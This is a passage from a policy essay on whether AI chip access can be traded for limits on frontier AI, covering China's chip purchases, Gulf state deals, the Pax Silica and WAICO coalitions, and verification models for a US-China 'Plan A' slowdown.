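Beijing may think China can manage without Nvidia. This is plausible for the H20, because Huawei's best chip already had several times the H20's processing power, although it was less convenient to program. China loses little by turning down a weak chip when a domestic one can do the same work. The explanation is less plausible for the H200, because Chinese companies have kept renting and smuggling chips of that quality, and the government seems to have approved some purchases.

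A desire to protect Chinese chipmakers fits the pattern better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Nvidia chip is worth 100 to an internet company and a Huawei chip at the same price is worth 60. The company buys from Nvidia. But if each Huawei sale also gives Huawei experience and income worth 50 to the country, the Huawei chip is worth 110 in total, and the government would rather the company bought that one.

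That reasoning holds only while Huawei has chips to sell. If its factories are fully booked, blocking the Nvidia purchase loses 100 with no offsetting gain. A government that reasoned this way would require Chinese chips where they were available and allow foreign ones to cover the shortage. Telling companies to buy the H200 only when necessary closely resembles that policy.

Beijing cites security as its reason, and its suspicion has some basis. In 2025 members of Congress proposed making exported AI chips report their location, one of the safeguards Belfield wants for his coalition. But Chinese companies had relied on Nvidia for years, and the regulator raised its security concerns just after Washington had allowed sales to resume. Lutnick had also said publicly that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The security fears may be sincere, but they don't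 explain why the government rejected one Nvidia chip and approved a stronger one a few months later.

The last explanation is that China was bargaining. A buyer who looks desperate gets poor terms, and China received a much better offer within five months of being allowed to buy the H20 again. It also wanted concessions beyond chip sales. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were asking for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have helped Huawei make more of its own chips.

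Protecting its own industry and bargaining account for most of what China did, including discouraging purchases without banning them outright. The evidence is circumstantial, because officials have not explained their decisions and much of the record comes from anonymous sources. It is still enough to show that Beijing considered how buying chips would affect its own industry, so the joining condition should not be read to mean that a state takes any chips that would help it. A coalition that offered China chips for restraint would also have to offer enough to make up for the harm to that industry.

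### The Gulf states pay in money and alignment

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia sought American chips much more openly and made greater concessions to get them. G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and give up its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

That did not immediately get the Emirates equal treatment. In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for buying AI chips and put the Emirates in the middle tier with India and Singapore. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, all three disliked the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. None of them was a leader in frontier AI, so their objection is some evidence, though not much, that even states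 behind the frontier dislike rules that would formally keep them there.

The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025. That month it agreed with the Emirates on a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported preliminary terms that would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

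In return, the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, keep chips from being passed on to China, and match their investment in data centers at home with investment in the United States. They had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May 2025 and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November. The Commerce Department then allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

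The published conditions concern where the chips go and who can access them, but do not limit the models that either country may train. Abu Dhabi continued to develop AI, and in September 2025 one of its universities and G42 released K2 Think, an open reasoning model.

The deal may limit Emirati AI development indirectly, through who runs the hardware. Under the reported terms, American companies would run four fifths of the imported chips, so an Emirati developer would need an American company's help to use those chips for a very large training run. Washington could restrain G42 this way without writing a rule about models. It would be much harder to do the same to China, which has its own cloud companies and wouldn't accept American ones in their place.

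The Gulf deals fit the joining condition for a state with a small strategic stake of its own. Neither country had much chance of beating the United States or China to the most advanced AI, so by buying American chips they gave up money and some freedom to deal with China, but little chance of winning that race. Saudi Arabia also received military commitments along with the chips. During the crown prince's visit in November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a defense agreement, and Trump promised to sell the Saudis F-35 fighters. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the Saudis would have given up for the chips alone, and the nuclear record suggests that military protection may have mattered more.

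### Pax Silica and China's rival organization

The closest thing to an AI coalition so far is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of AI inputs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. China responded in July 2026 with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The two sides have produced a total of four agreements in a year.

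| Agreement | Signed | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | From December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains and sensitive technology |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Light regulation, investment and joint projects |
| WAICO agreement | July 2026 | 29 | Civilian cooperation, shared approaches to standards and safety |
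| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 at first | Protection of AI technology from theft and illegal transfer |

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the first seven members of Pax Silica. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, held out for months before joining at a summit in June 2026, along with Germany, the EU, Kazakhstan and six others. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. All five chip-producing economies that Belfield needs to found his coalition are therefore already cooperating in one.

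But this coalition wants its members to regulate less. The signatories of June's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, aim for "a pro-growth regulatory environment" that helps companies test, deploy and expand AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. A government that wanted to keep its standing in Pax Silica would have more reason to drop a cap on frontier models than to adopt one.

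The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a statement on a February summit in New Delhi, paired the promotion of American exports with "the rejection of global governance". By June, the State Department was slightly more flexible. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported that a department official saw possible benefits in working with allies on some harms, though the administration still opposed international frameworks for AI.

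WAICO puts more emphasis on safety, but it doesn't seem to require restraint either. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's official summary of the founding agreement mentions common approaches to governance and safety, but not computing power, procurement or controlled technology. China is offering developing countries open models, training and a say in international rules. WAICO's members include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and Pakistan.

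### A letter that Washington may never have sent

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on June 25, 2026 and WAICO three weeks later, and it is the only country known to belong to both. In August Reuters obtained a draft letter in which the State Department told its AI partners that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations clashed with Washington's. The draft did not name China, but an American official was more direct, telling Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says the State Department addressed the draft to the 35 signatories of the June statement, who include the United States.

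The State Department is not publicly known to have sent the letter. Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send it or whether officials might still change the text. There was still no public evidence on September 10 that Kazakhstan had received such a demand, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026), and no report since then says otherwise. The letter therefore shows what some officials were considering, but it doesn't yet show how countries respond when they have to choose.

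It is also hard to say what a country would lose if it were excluded from Pax Silica. Members can take part in joint AI investments and get what the Atlantic Council calls "concierge" help in buying American AI products. In a copy of the declaration on a Lithuanian government website, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" when it comes to AI technology, which commits them to try but not to supply any set number of chips. Reuters did not report any threat in the draft to stop selling chips to a country that left.

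The money on offer through Pax Silica is also modest. Tanner and colleagues describe a first round of three grants, each between $1 million and $50 million, for a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals. That is at most $150 million for the whole coalition. By comparison, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed agreements with a stated value of more than $15 billion during a single presidential visit in July. Announced deals often shrink, and Pax Silica may lead to large private investments later, but as of August the American offer was not large enough to clearly outweigh the Chinese one for Kazakhstan.

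Kazakhstan also has leverage through uranium. It mined about 40 percent of the world's supply in 2025 and provided 28 percent of what American civilian reactors received. Expelling it from Pax Silica would therefore work against the group's purpose of securing supplies. In January Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, distinguished between minerals and semiconductor manufacturing when asked about partners close to China. This suggests a milder penalty, in which Kazakhstan would keep its mining projects but lose access to the most sensitive technology.

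### When outsiders have another club to join

Kazakh officials have not commented on the letter but have kept working with China. Four days after the Reuters report, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research. President Tokayev later said that AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure", though nobody has shown that he was responding to the letter. An analyst told RFE/RL (2026) that American pressure could easily backfire, and doubted that Kazakhstan would side with the United States over China on certain questions.

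An aide to the president of Uzbekistan, which belongs only to WAICO, was blunter. In Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026), he praised American chips and models for their quality and Chinese models for their price, and said "we would like to have access to both."

These reactions show a gap in Nordhaus's model, which has only one club. A country outside that club trades alone and pays the tariff. With two clubs, a state that leaves one can still have the benefits of the other. Suppose membership of the American club is worth 30 to a country and membership of the Chinese club is worth 25. The country would prefer to belong to both, for a total of 55. If Washington makes it choose, it stays in the American club but loses the 25 from the Chinese one. If American membership is worth only 10, it responds to the same ultimatum by choosing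 the Chinese club.

A coalition that demanded real limits would face a worse version of this problem. Each limit would make membership less valuable, and a rival could recruit members by asking for less. If safety rules reduced the value of the American offer in the example by 10, it would fall from 30 to 20, below the Chinese offer of 25. The country would still choose the American offer if Washington demanded only loyalty.

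The American coalition may become harder to leave over time. In *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk argues that a country that builds on American chips, cloud services and models will find it expensive to switch for decades. If he is right, Washington could attract members on easy terms now and have far more leverage over them later. But governments can foresee this too, and Fedasiuk warns of a backlash if Washington treats its partners as vassals.

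In November ten members of Pax Silica took a step toward common controls by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The first signatories included the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, India, Qatar and the Emirates, and Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to follow within a week, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026). The signatories promised to do more to protect AI technology that would give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that they will set up five working groups and that the agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Qatar and the Emirates might eventually have to police their data centers more strictly, but they still decide what their own developers build.

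### Washington cuts off foreign users of two models

The most abrupt denial of 2026 involved models rather than chips, and it applied to allies as well as rivals. On June 12 Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. That included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it had to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models stayed available.

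The ban evidently didn't last for the whole product line, because Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November and described it as generally available. But the ban came at an awkward time. A few days after the order, leaders of the G7 group of large democracies met in France and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models (Stan 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). As they finished, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join the organization that became WAICO.

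In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Cameron Kerry of Brookings argues that the order undercut the administration's own drive to export American AI when many governments already wanted to depend less on American AI. That seems right, because the order set no terms for keeping access. A coalition that threatens a state is supposed to tell it how to avoid the penalty, but a Japanese bank or British ministry that lost Fable 5 in June had broken no rule and could not get the model back by promising to follow one.

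Beijing might do something similar. Reuters reported in August that the Chinese government was considering limiting foreign access to some of the country's leading models. Such limits would weaken WAICO's main attraction for countries such as Uzbekistan, although these countries could keep any open-weight models they had already downloaded.

### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue of the Trump-Xi summits in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg reports that Bessent proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. This would be useful in a crisis, and neither country would have to give up any capability.

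Before meeting Xi in Washington that week, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, but did not say what either country should give up to ensure this. After the summit, the United States announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

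The companies offered more ambitious ideas. At the UN Security Council, Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check that others keep their promises. Sam Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would again.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), but he gave no details. China's account repeated that AI should stay under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military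 SI* (2026).

If both countries honored the military promise, it would limit how their armed forces use AI, which matters to the balance of power. But both could keep training more capable models and give them to their generals, provided a person remained involved. A government with a very large strategic stake could therefore accept the promise without giving up much chance of prevailing.

Chips were part of the wider bargaining, since Xi had asked for looser controls in September. But neither government is known to have announced that chips would be a reward for accepting limits on AI. The same leaders discussed both subjects in the same weeks, apparently without linking them. Meanwhile, Washington was adding restrictions. The San Francisco Declaration came just before the Shenzhen meeting, and in the same month American officials moved against rented and smuggled chips.

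### Why restraint hasn't been on the price list

Across these cases, governments supplied magnets, invested, tightened security, or distanced themselves from Huawei in exchange for American technology. These are real sacrifices, and the Gulf deals show that access to chips can lead a state that needs them and has little hope of leading in AI to align much more closely with the United States. The cases provide some evidence about the penalty side of the joining condition but almost none about the strategic side, because no deal required a state to accept a lower chance of prevailing.

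China's case comes closest to the question here, since its stake is probably large and it has shown that it will forgo useful chips to help its own industry. But the H20 and H200 offers put no limits on American developers, so China's response to them doesn't show that it would refuse chips in return for a shared cap on frontier models. Such a cap would also slow China's rival, which might be worth more to China than the chips.

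Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that an offer of chips would appeal to governments. Limits are less popular, and Pakistan told the Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A coalition that traded chips for limits would use denial of technology to promote safety, so its founders should expect many of the states they hope to recruit to raise the same objection.

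## Whether each side can trust the exchange of restraint for access

A coalition could answer Pakistan's complaint by supplying technology to states that accepted its limits. But the suppliers could later stop deliveries, and a member could take the chips and stop complying. The joining condition assumes that both sides keep their commitments. A government that doubts this may refuse a bargain even if its terms are favorable.

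### Depending on chips that others can withhold

A state that accepts limits has some reason to fear losing access later. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and users lost access even though they had broken no rules.

Joining can also make a cutoff more harmful. A member has less reason than an outsider to build its own chip industry, so if the coalition stops supplying chips after five years, the member may be worse off than if it had never joined.

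The earlier example included a state that has a 20 percent chance of prevailing as a member and a 15 percent chance outside, and that saves 50 in income by joining. Suppose that a cutoff would leave it with a 5 percent chance because it had neglected its own industry for years. The table shows what the state gains by joining, ignoring the income it would also lose in a cutoff.

| Strategic stake | Supply certain | 40% risk of cutoff | 60% risk of cutoff |
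|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +75 | +45 | +30 |
| 2,000 | +150 | +30 | −30 |
| 10,000 | +550 | −50 | −350 |

The state that cares most about prevailing gains the most from joining the exchange when the supply of chips and other AI inputs is assured, but it is also the first to refuse when that supply is doubtful.

Once a member depends on the coalition's chips, the coalition could threaten to cut them off unless the member accepts stricter limits or makes concessions unrelated to AI. It might never need to carry out the threat. Drezner's work on sanctions suggests that a government would worry most about such demands if it expected further conflict with the suppliers.

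Some of the safeguards Belfield proposes would increase the importing state's dependence. Besides remote approval for each chip, he describes multiparty control, in which a large training run can begin only after every party approves it cryptographically. The importing state could then veto other members' training runs, which might reassure it about its rivals. But the other members could veto its runs too, and neither safeguard would oblige anyone to sell it the next generation of chips.

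### Taking the chips and leaving

The coalition has the opposite worry, that a state will join, collect chips and leave. Belfield's claim that leading chips are "hard to stockpile" suggests this risk is limited, because the state would soon need newer ones.

This is convincing as long as frontier AI keeps advancing. Suppose a member state leaves with 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and can't buy any more. If the world total doubles every year, the state's share falls to a little over 1 percent in three years.

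Under a halt, though, the other states have stopped building more capable models, so a state that leaves only has to surpass a fixed level of capability. Its old chips may be enough, especially if its researchers find more efficient methods. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the same chips could do 27 times as much after three years. Belfield's argument therefore applies better to his own coalition, whose members keep advancing, than to a halt.

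Chipmaking machines are a bigger risk than chips. One draft treaty to halt superintelligence presumes approval for sales of AI chips within member states, but not for sales of the machines that make them. The stricter rule for machines reflects a particular concern that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. But it would leave members exposed to having their chip supply cut off.

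Scher and colleagues' proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, would also penalise withdrawal. A state that left would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence. The remaining members could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

Finke's withdrawal clause, by contrast, would let a member resume development after four months if an outsider was about to overtake it. That would suit a state that feared outsiders, while a state that feared its partners would prefer MIRI's version. MIRI's version also relies on the departing state to cooperate when it has the most reason to refuse, so compliance would depend mostly on the threat of sanctions or sabotage.

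### What inspectors might see

Inspection could make a state more vulnerable even if it intended to comply. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but inspectors could catch cheating if they had enough access. For an agreement to work, inspectors have to see enough to detect a violation without learning so much that their government would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

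In their model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspectors would report a violation at once, and the other side could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. Neither would be militarily worse off for signing, and both would save the cost of an arms race. On this view, a very large strategic stake need not prevent an agreement on AI, and the obstacle is what inspectors would learn beyond whether a state was complying.

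Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. The country had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspecting his palaces would have shown how to get past his guards. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

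Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly for fear of revealing how low its military supplies were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

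Frontier AI has something in common with both. Large data centers, like battleships, are hard to hide and take time to build. But outsiders cannot see whether the chips are running a customer service program or training a banned model, and checking might expose a company's methods or an intelligence agency's work. By this reasoning, a limit on the number of large data centers would be much easier to agree on than a limit on what they do.

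The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles is a more hopeful example. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. It later proposed giving inspectors access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the remaining risk acceptable. An AI agreement would need a similar device that could recognise a forbidden training run while revealing almost nothing else.

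Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. That would work only if both sides trusted the inspector, and it is hard to think of an organization that both Washington and Beijing would let into their most sensitive data centers.

### The Plan A proposal

Plan A is a detailed proposal for an agreement between rivals that expect each other to cheat. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo wants about a decade of slower, more open development instead of a race, according to a summary of his interview with Rodriguez and Cox.

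In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. They let AI improve under a shared ceiling, pause in 2035 when it matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how they would check on each other:

- They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, with inspectors from both countries in the factories.
- They use sales records and other evidence to find existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent.
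- They move the chips to licensed data centers that both sides can audit. The monitoring technology would take another one or two years to develop.

China might agree because it shares some American fears about AI and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Under the plan's reasoning, the United States would agree because its government can't safely slow its own companies while China keeps going. Each country would mainly get the other's restraint, and neither would join to get chips from the other.

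### How much monitoring two rivals would pay for

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines whether two countries would voluntarily enter an agreement like this and then keep to it. In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, which it gets through publications, for example. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research.

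The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly continue. If inspectors discover a secret program in time, the other country restarts its own and the race resumes; otherwise, the cheating succeeds.

Gan gives each country 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. A country whose rival cheats successfully gets 0.6. These numbers lead to two tests:

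- **Deterrence.** A cheat that inspectors catch in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If they have a 32 percent chance of catching it, cheating is worth about 2.5 on average, the same as complying.
- **Voluntary entry.** Each country gains 1.5 by pausing with its rival instead of racing. If its share of the monitoring costs more than that, it does better to refuse.

The agreement can work only if monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. At the beginning, this monitoring costs each country 0.86, which is no more than either gains, so both would accept.

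The cost then rises because the countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a secret program that starts later has more chips and closes it faster. Inspectors have less time to find the program, so they have to look harder to keep the same 32 percent chance.

| Months into the pause | Months available to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
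|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

In the model, the cost exceeds the gain after 18.9 months, although the planned pause is 36 months long. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. After that, a secret program would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart, so this version of the model stops applying. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. With a two-month delay in restarting the leader's program, the cost exceeds the gain after 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

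### How far to trust the 18.9 months

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring price to illustrate the argument, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The result changes when he uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

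The model also sets a low standard for deterrence. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that feared domination would surely want better odds. By Gan's formula, even a 50 percent chance of catching cheating in time would cost 1.56 at the start, slightly more than either country gains, and a 90 percent chance would cost about 5.2.

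A larger strategic stake can shorten or lengthen the agreement. If each country valued control of the future twice as much as Gan assumes, his formulas would move the limit up to about month 11, because cheating would become more tempting. If each valued it ten times as much, the limit would move past month 30, because a catastrophe would destroy something far more valuable to them and both would give up far more to avoid a race. This result depends on governments believing that racing is much more dangerous than pausing. Gan assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race and a 10 percent chance in a mutual pause.

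Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive in itself. But in his example, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for the whole 36 months passes the level at which the leader paused, yet still doesn't reach the most advanced AI first. A government that cared only about who reaches the most advanced AI first would have less to fear from cheating.

He also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might reveal. If revealing those secrets were as bad for each country as spending those resources, the total burden of monitoring would double, and no agreement would start.

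Gan's results are most awkward for a coalition that offers chips as a reward, because every shipment that makes joining more attractive to China would also make it easier for China to break the agreement quickly. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. In that case, the two countries could not reach an agreement at Gan's original monitoring price, but they could begin one at half that price. A coalition that planned to share chips would therefore need cheap inspection first.

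Gan suggests gaining time by also requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research and having inspectors check that they do. This would make cooperation safer and worth more to each country. In his example, it raises the limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

### Who would enforce Plan A

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a similar criticism of growing computing power. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while software held AI progress back. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, runaway progress that would otherwise have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same progress might take about a day.

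The plan addresses the trust problem by making each country's data centers easy for the other to destroy. The United States would put most of its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If the deal broke down, each country would still have a reserve of chips, roughly in the proportions that existed before the deal.

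Forethought doubts that a government would go through with destroying a cheating country's data centers, because it would expect to lose its own in return. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear-armed countries from attacking each other, but here it would also discourage them from enforcing the agreement. The government might also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval, which governments might find even harder to accept.

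*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously deteriorating in its first ten years. That would be about 7 percent a year if the risk were steady. The post puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the agreement's members, or coming close enough to force them to act, at around 20 percent. A government that shared these estimates might still prefer Plan A to an immediate race, but it would want to know where it would stand if the agreement collapsed.

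### Binding the main rival at the same time

The most valuable thing a coalition could offer a state that sees frontier AI as decisive is a limit on that state's main rival that starts on the same day as the state's own. This would make joining safer and give the state a reason to stay, because leaving would also free its rival.

But the same rules can affect each side differently. In Plan A, the United States' share of the world's computing power falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 percent to 20 percent. The United States therefore goes from having ten times China's computing power to having less than twice as much. China also catches up on methods, because companies have to publish their algorithms.

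If the deal ended and both sides destroyed their exposed data centers, the reserves would restore the old ten-to-one ratio. China would therefore have good reason to keep its exposed data centers, and the United States could reasonably doubt that China would destroy them. Forethought still thinks the plan would do more to prevent an AI takeover than to increase the chance of Chinese dominance, but it wants a version that better preserves the present balance. China would presumably find that version less attractive.

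### Lighter limits for some members

A coalition could ask less of reluctant states. Iverson's *Tiered Climate Clubs* (2024) tests this idea with a modified version of Nordhaus's model. A small first tier of countries sets a high carbon price, and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. The first tier sets the fraction as high as it can without provoking a trade war.

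In the main results, the United States and the EU form the first tier and price carbon at 60 percent of the efficient level. The other countries charge 43 percent of that price, or about 26 percent of the efficient level. Global emissions cuts reach 32 percent of the efficient amount, compared with 7 percent when every country acts alone and 9 percent when the United States and the EU form an ordinary two-member club.

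The first tier does more because the others match part of its effort. Suppose the same rule applied to delays in releasing AI models, and the United States held back each model for ten months. China would have to hold back its own for 4.3 months. The United States would lose 5.7 months of its seven-month lead if China complied, but it would end up three months behind if China didn't wait at all.

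Partial effort is less useful in AI, however. A ton of carbon that India doesn't emit helps the climate even if India could have cut more. But if a coalition wants to prevent a particular dangerous AI system, one state with looser rules might build it. A state leading in AI would also be reluctant to give its closest rival easier terms. Lighter limits, such as a simple reporting rule for data centers, make more sense for states with no frontier developers, but those states were already the easiest to recruit.

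Tiers can also cause resentment. Iverson acknowledges that critics may see his club as "neocolonial bullying", and Belfield expects a chip agreement to draw the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Iverson replies that second-tier countries would gain the most, since they would avoid much climate damage at a lower cost. A government that expected AI to determine which states dominate would be unlikely to accept that argument if being in the second tier meant staying behind in AI.

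### Guaranteed supply

A coalition could reduce the fear of a cutoff by delivering chips in advance, letting a member keep a reserve on its own territory, or promising to stop supply only after an independent agency finds a violation.

In the cutoff example, suppose a reserve raised the chance that a state with a stake of 10,000 would prevail after a cutoff from 5 to 12 percent. With a 40 percent risk of cutoff, joining would then be worth 230 to the state instead of −50. The coalition could make this improvement without loosening its limits.

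The same reserve would help a state that planned to leave the agreement. The more secure a member's supply, the less the coalition can threaten to take away, so if both sides are suspicious, a guarantee strong enough to reassure the member may be too strong for the coalition to accept. Inspectors could keep the reserve sealed until a supplier broke its promise, but the two sides would have to agree on who decides whether it had.

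The exchange also depends on governments continuing to honor their promises. A later American president, for example, could override an agency's finding with an export order. Deliveries spread over many years would build a record of good faith, but a government that expected the race to end by 2030 couldn't wait that long.

### Shared benefits

Plan A would offer most other countries data centers on their territory, access to the jointly supervised AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems produced. The MIRI team's proposal would let members use the coalition's chip clusters for beneficial applications, with technical help and lower costs for poorer countries. This would give them many of the economic benefits of AI without letting them build their own frontier models, which may be enough for a middle power.

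Nordhaus objects to side payments on the grounds that members would never stop bargaining over them. The same objection applies to an AI coalition, whose members would have a lot to bargain over, including computing time, access to models, cash and the location of data centers. A chip-producing country could threaten to leave unless it received a larger share, and others might then ask for the same.

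Iverson's results suggest that transfers aren't always so harmful. He finds three stable first tiers, in which the EU joins the United States, Britain or Australia. With very small transfers, every country can do at least as well under the EU-US version as under the other two. A modest payment can apparently help countries settle on a better coalition, but a payment large enough to compensate a superpower for giving up its chance of dominance might not.

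A state that sees AI as decisive would also have reason to doubt a promise of future wealth. If a rival did gain a decisive advantage, it could stop sharing the benefits and nobody could make it continue. The state would therefore want its share early, while it could still retaliate if the rival stopped sharing. It would probably want that share in chips, which would also give it the means to break the agreement.
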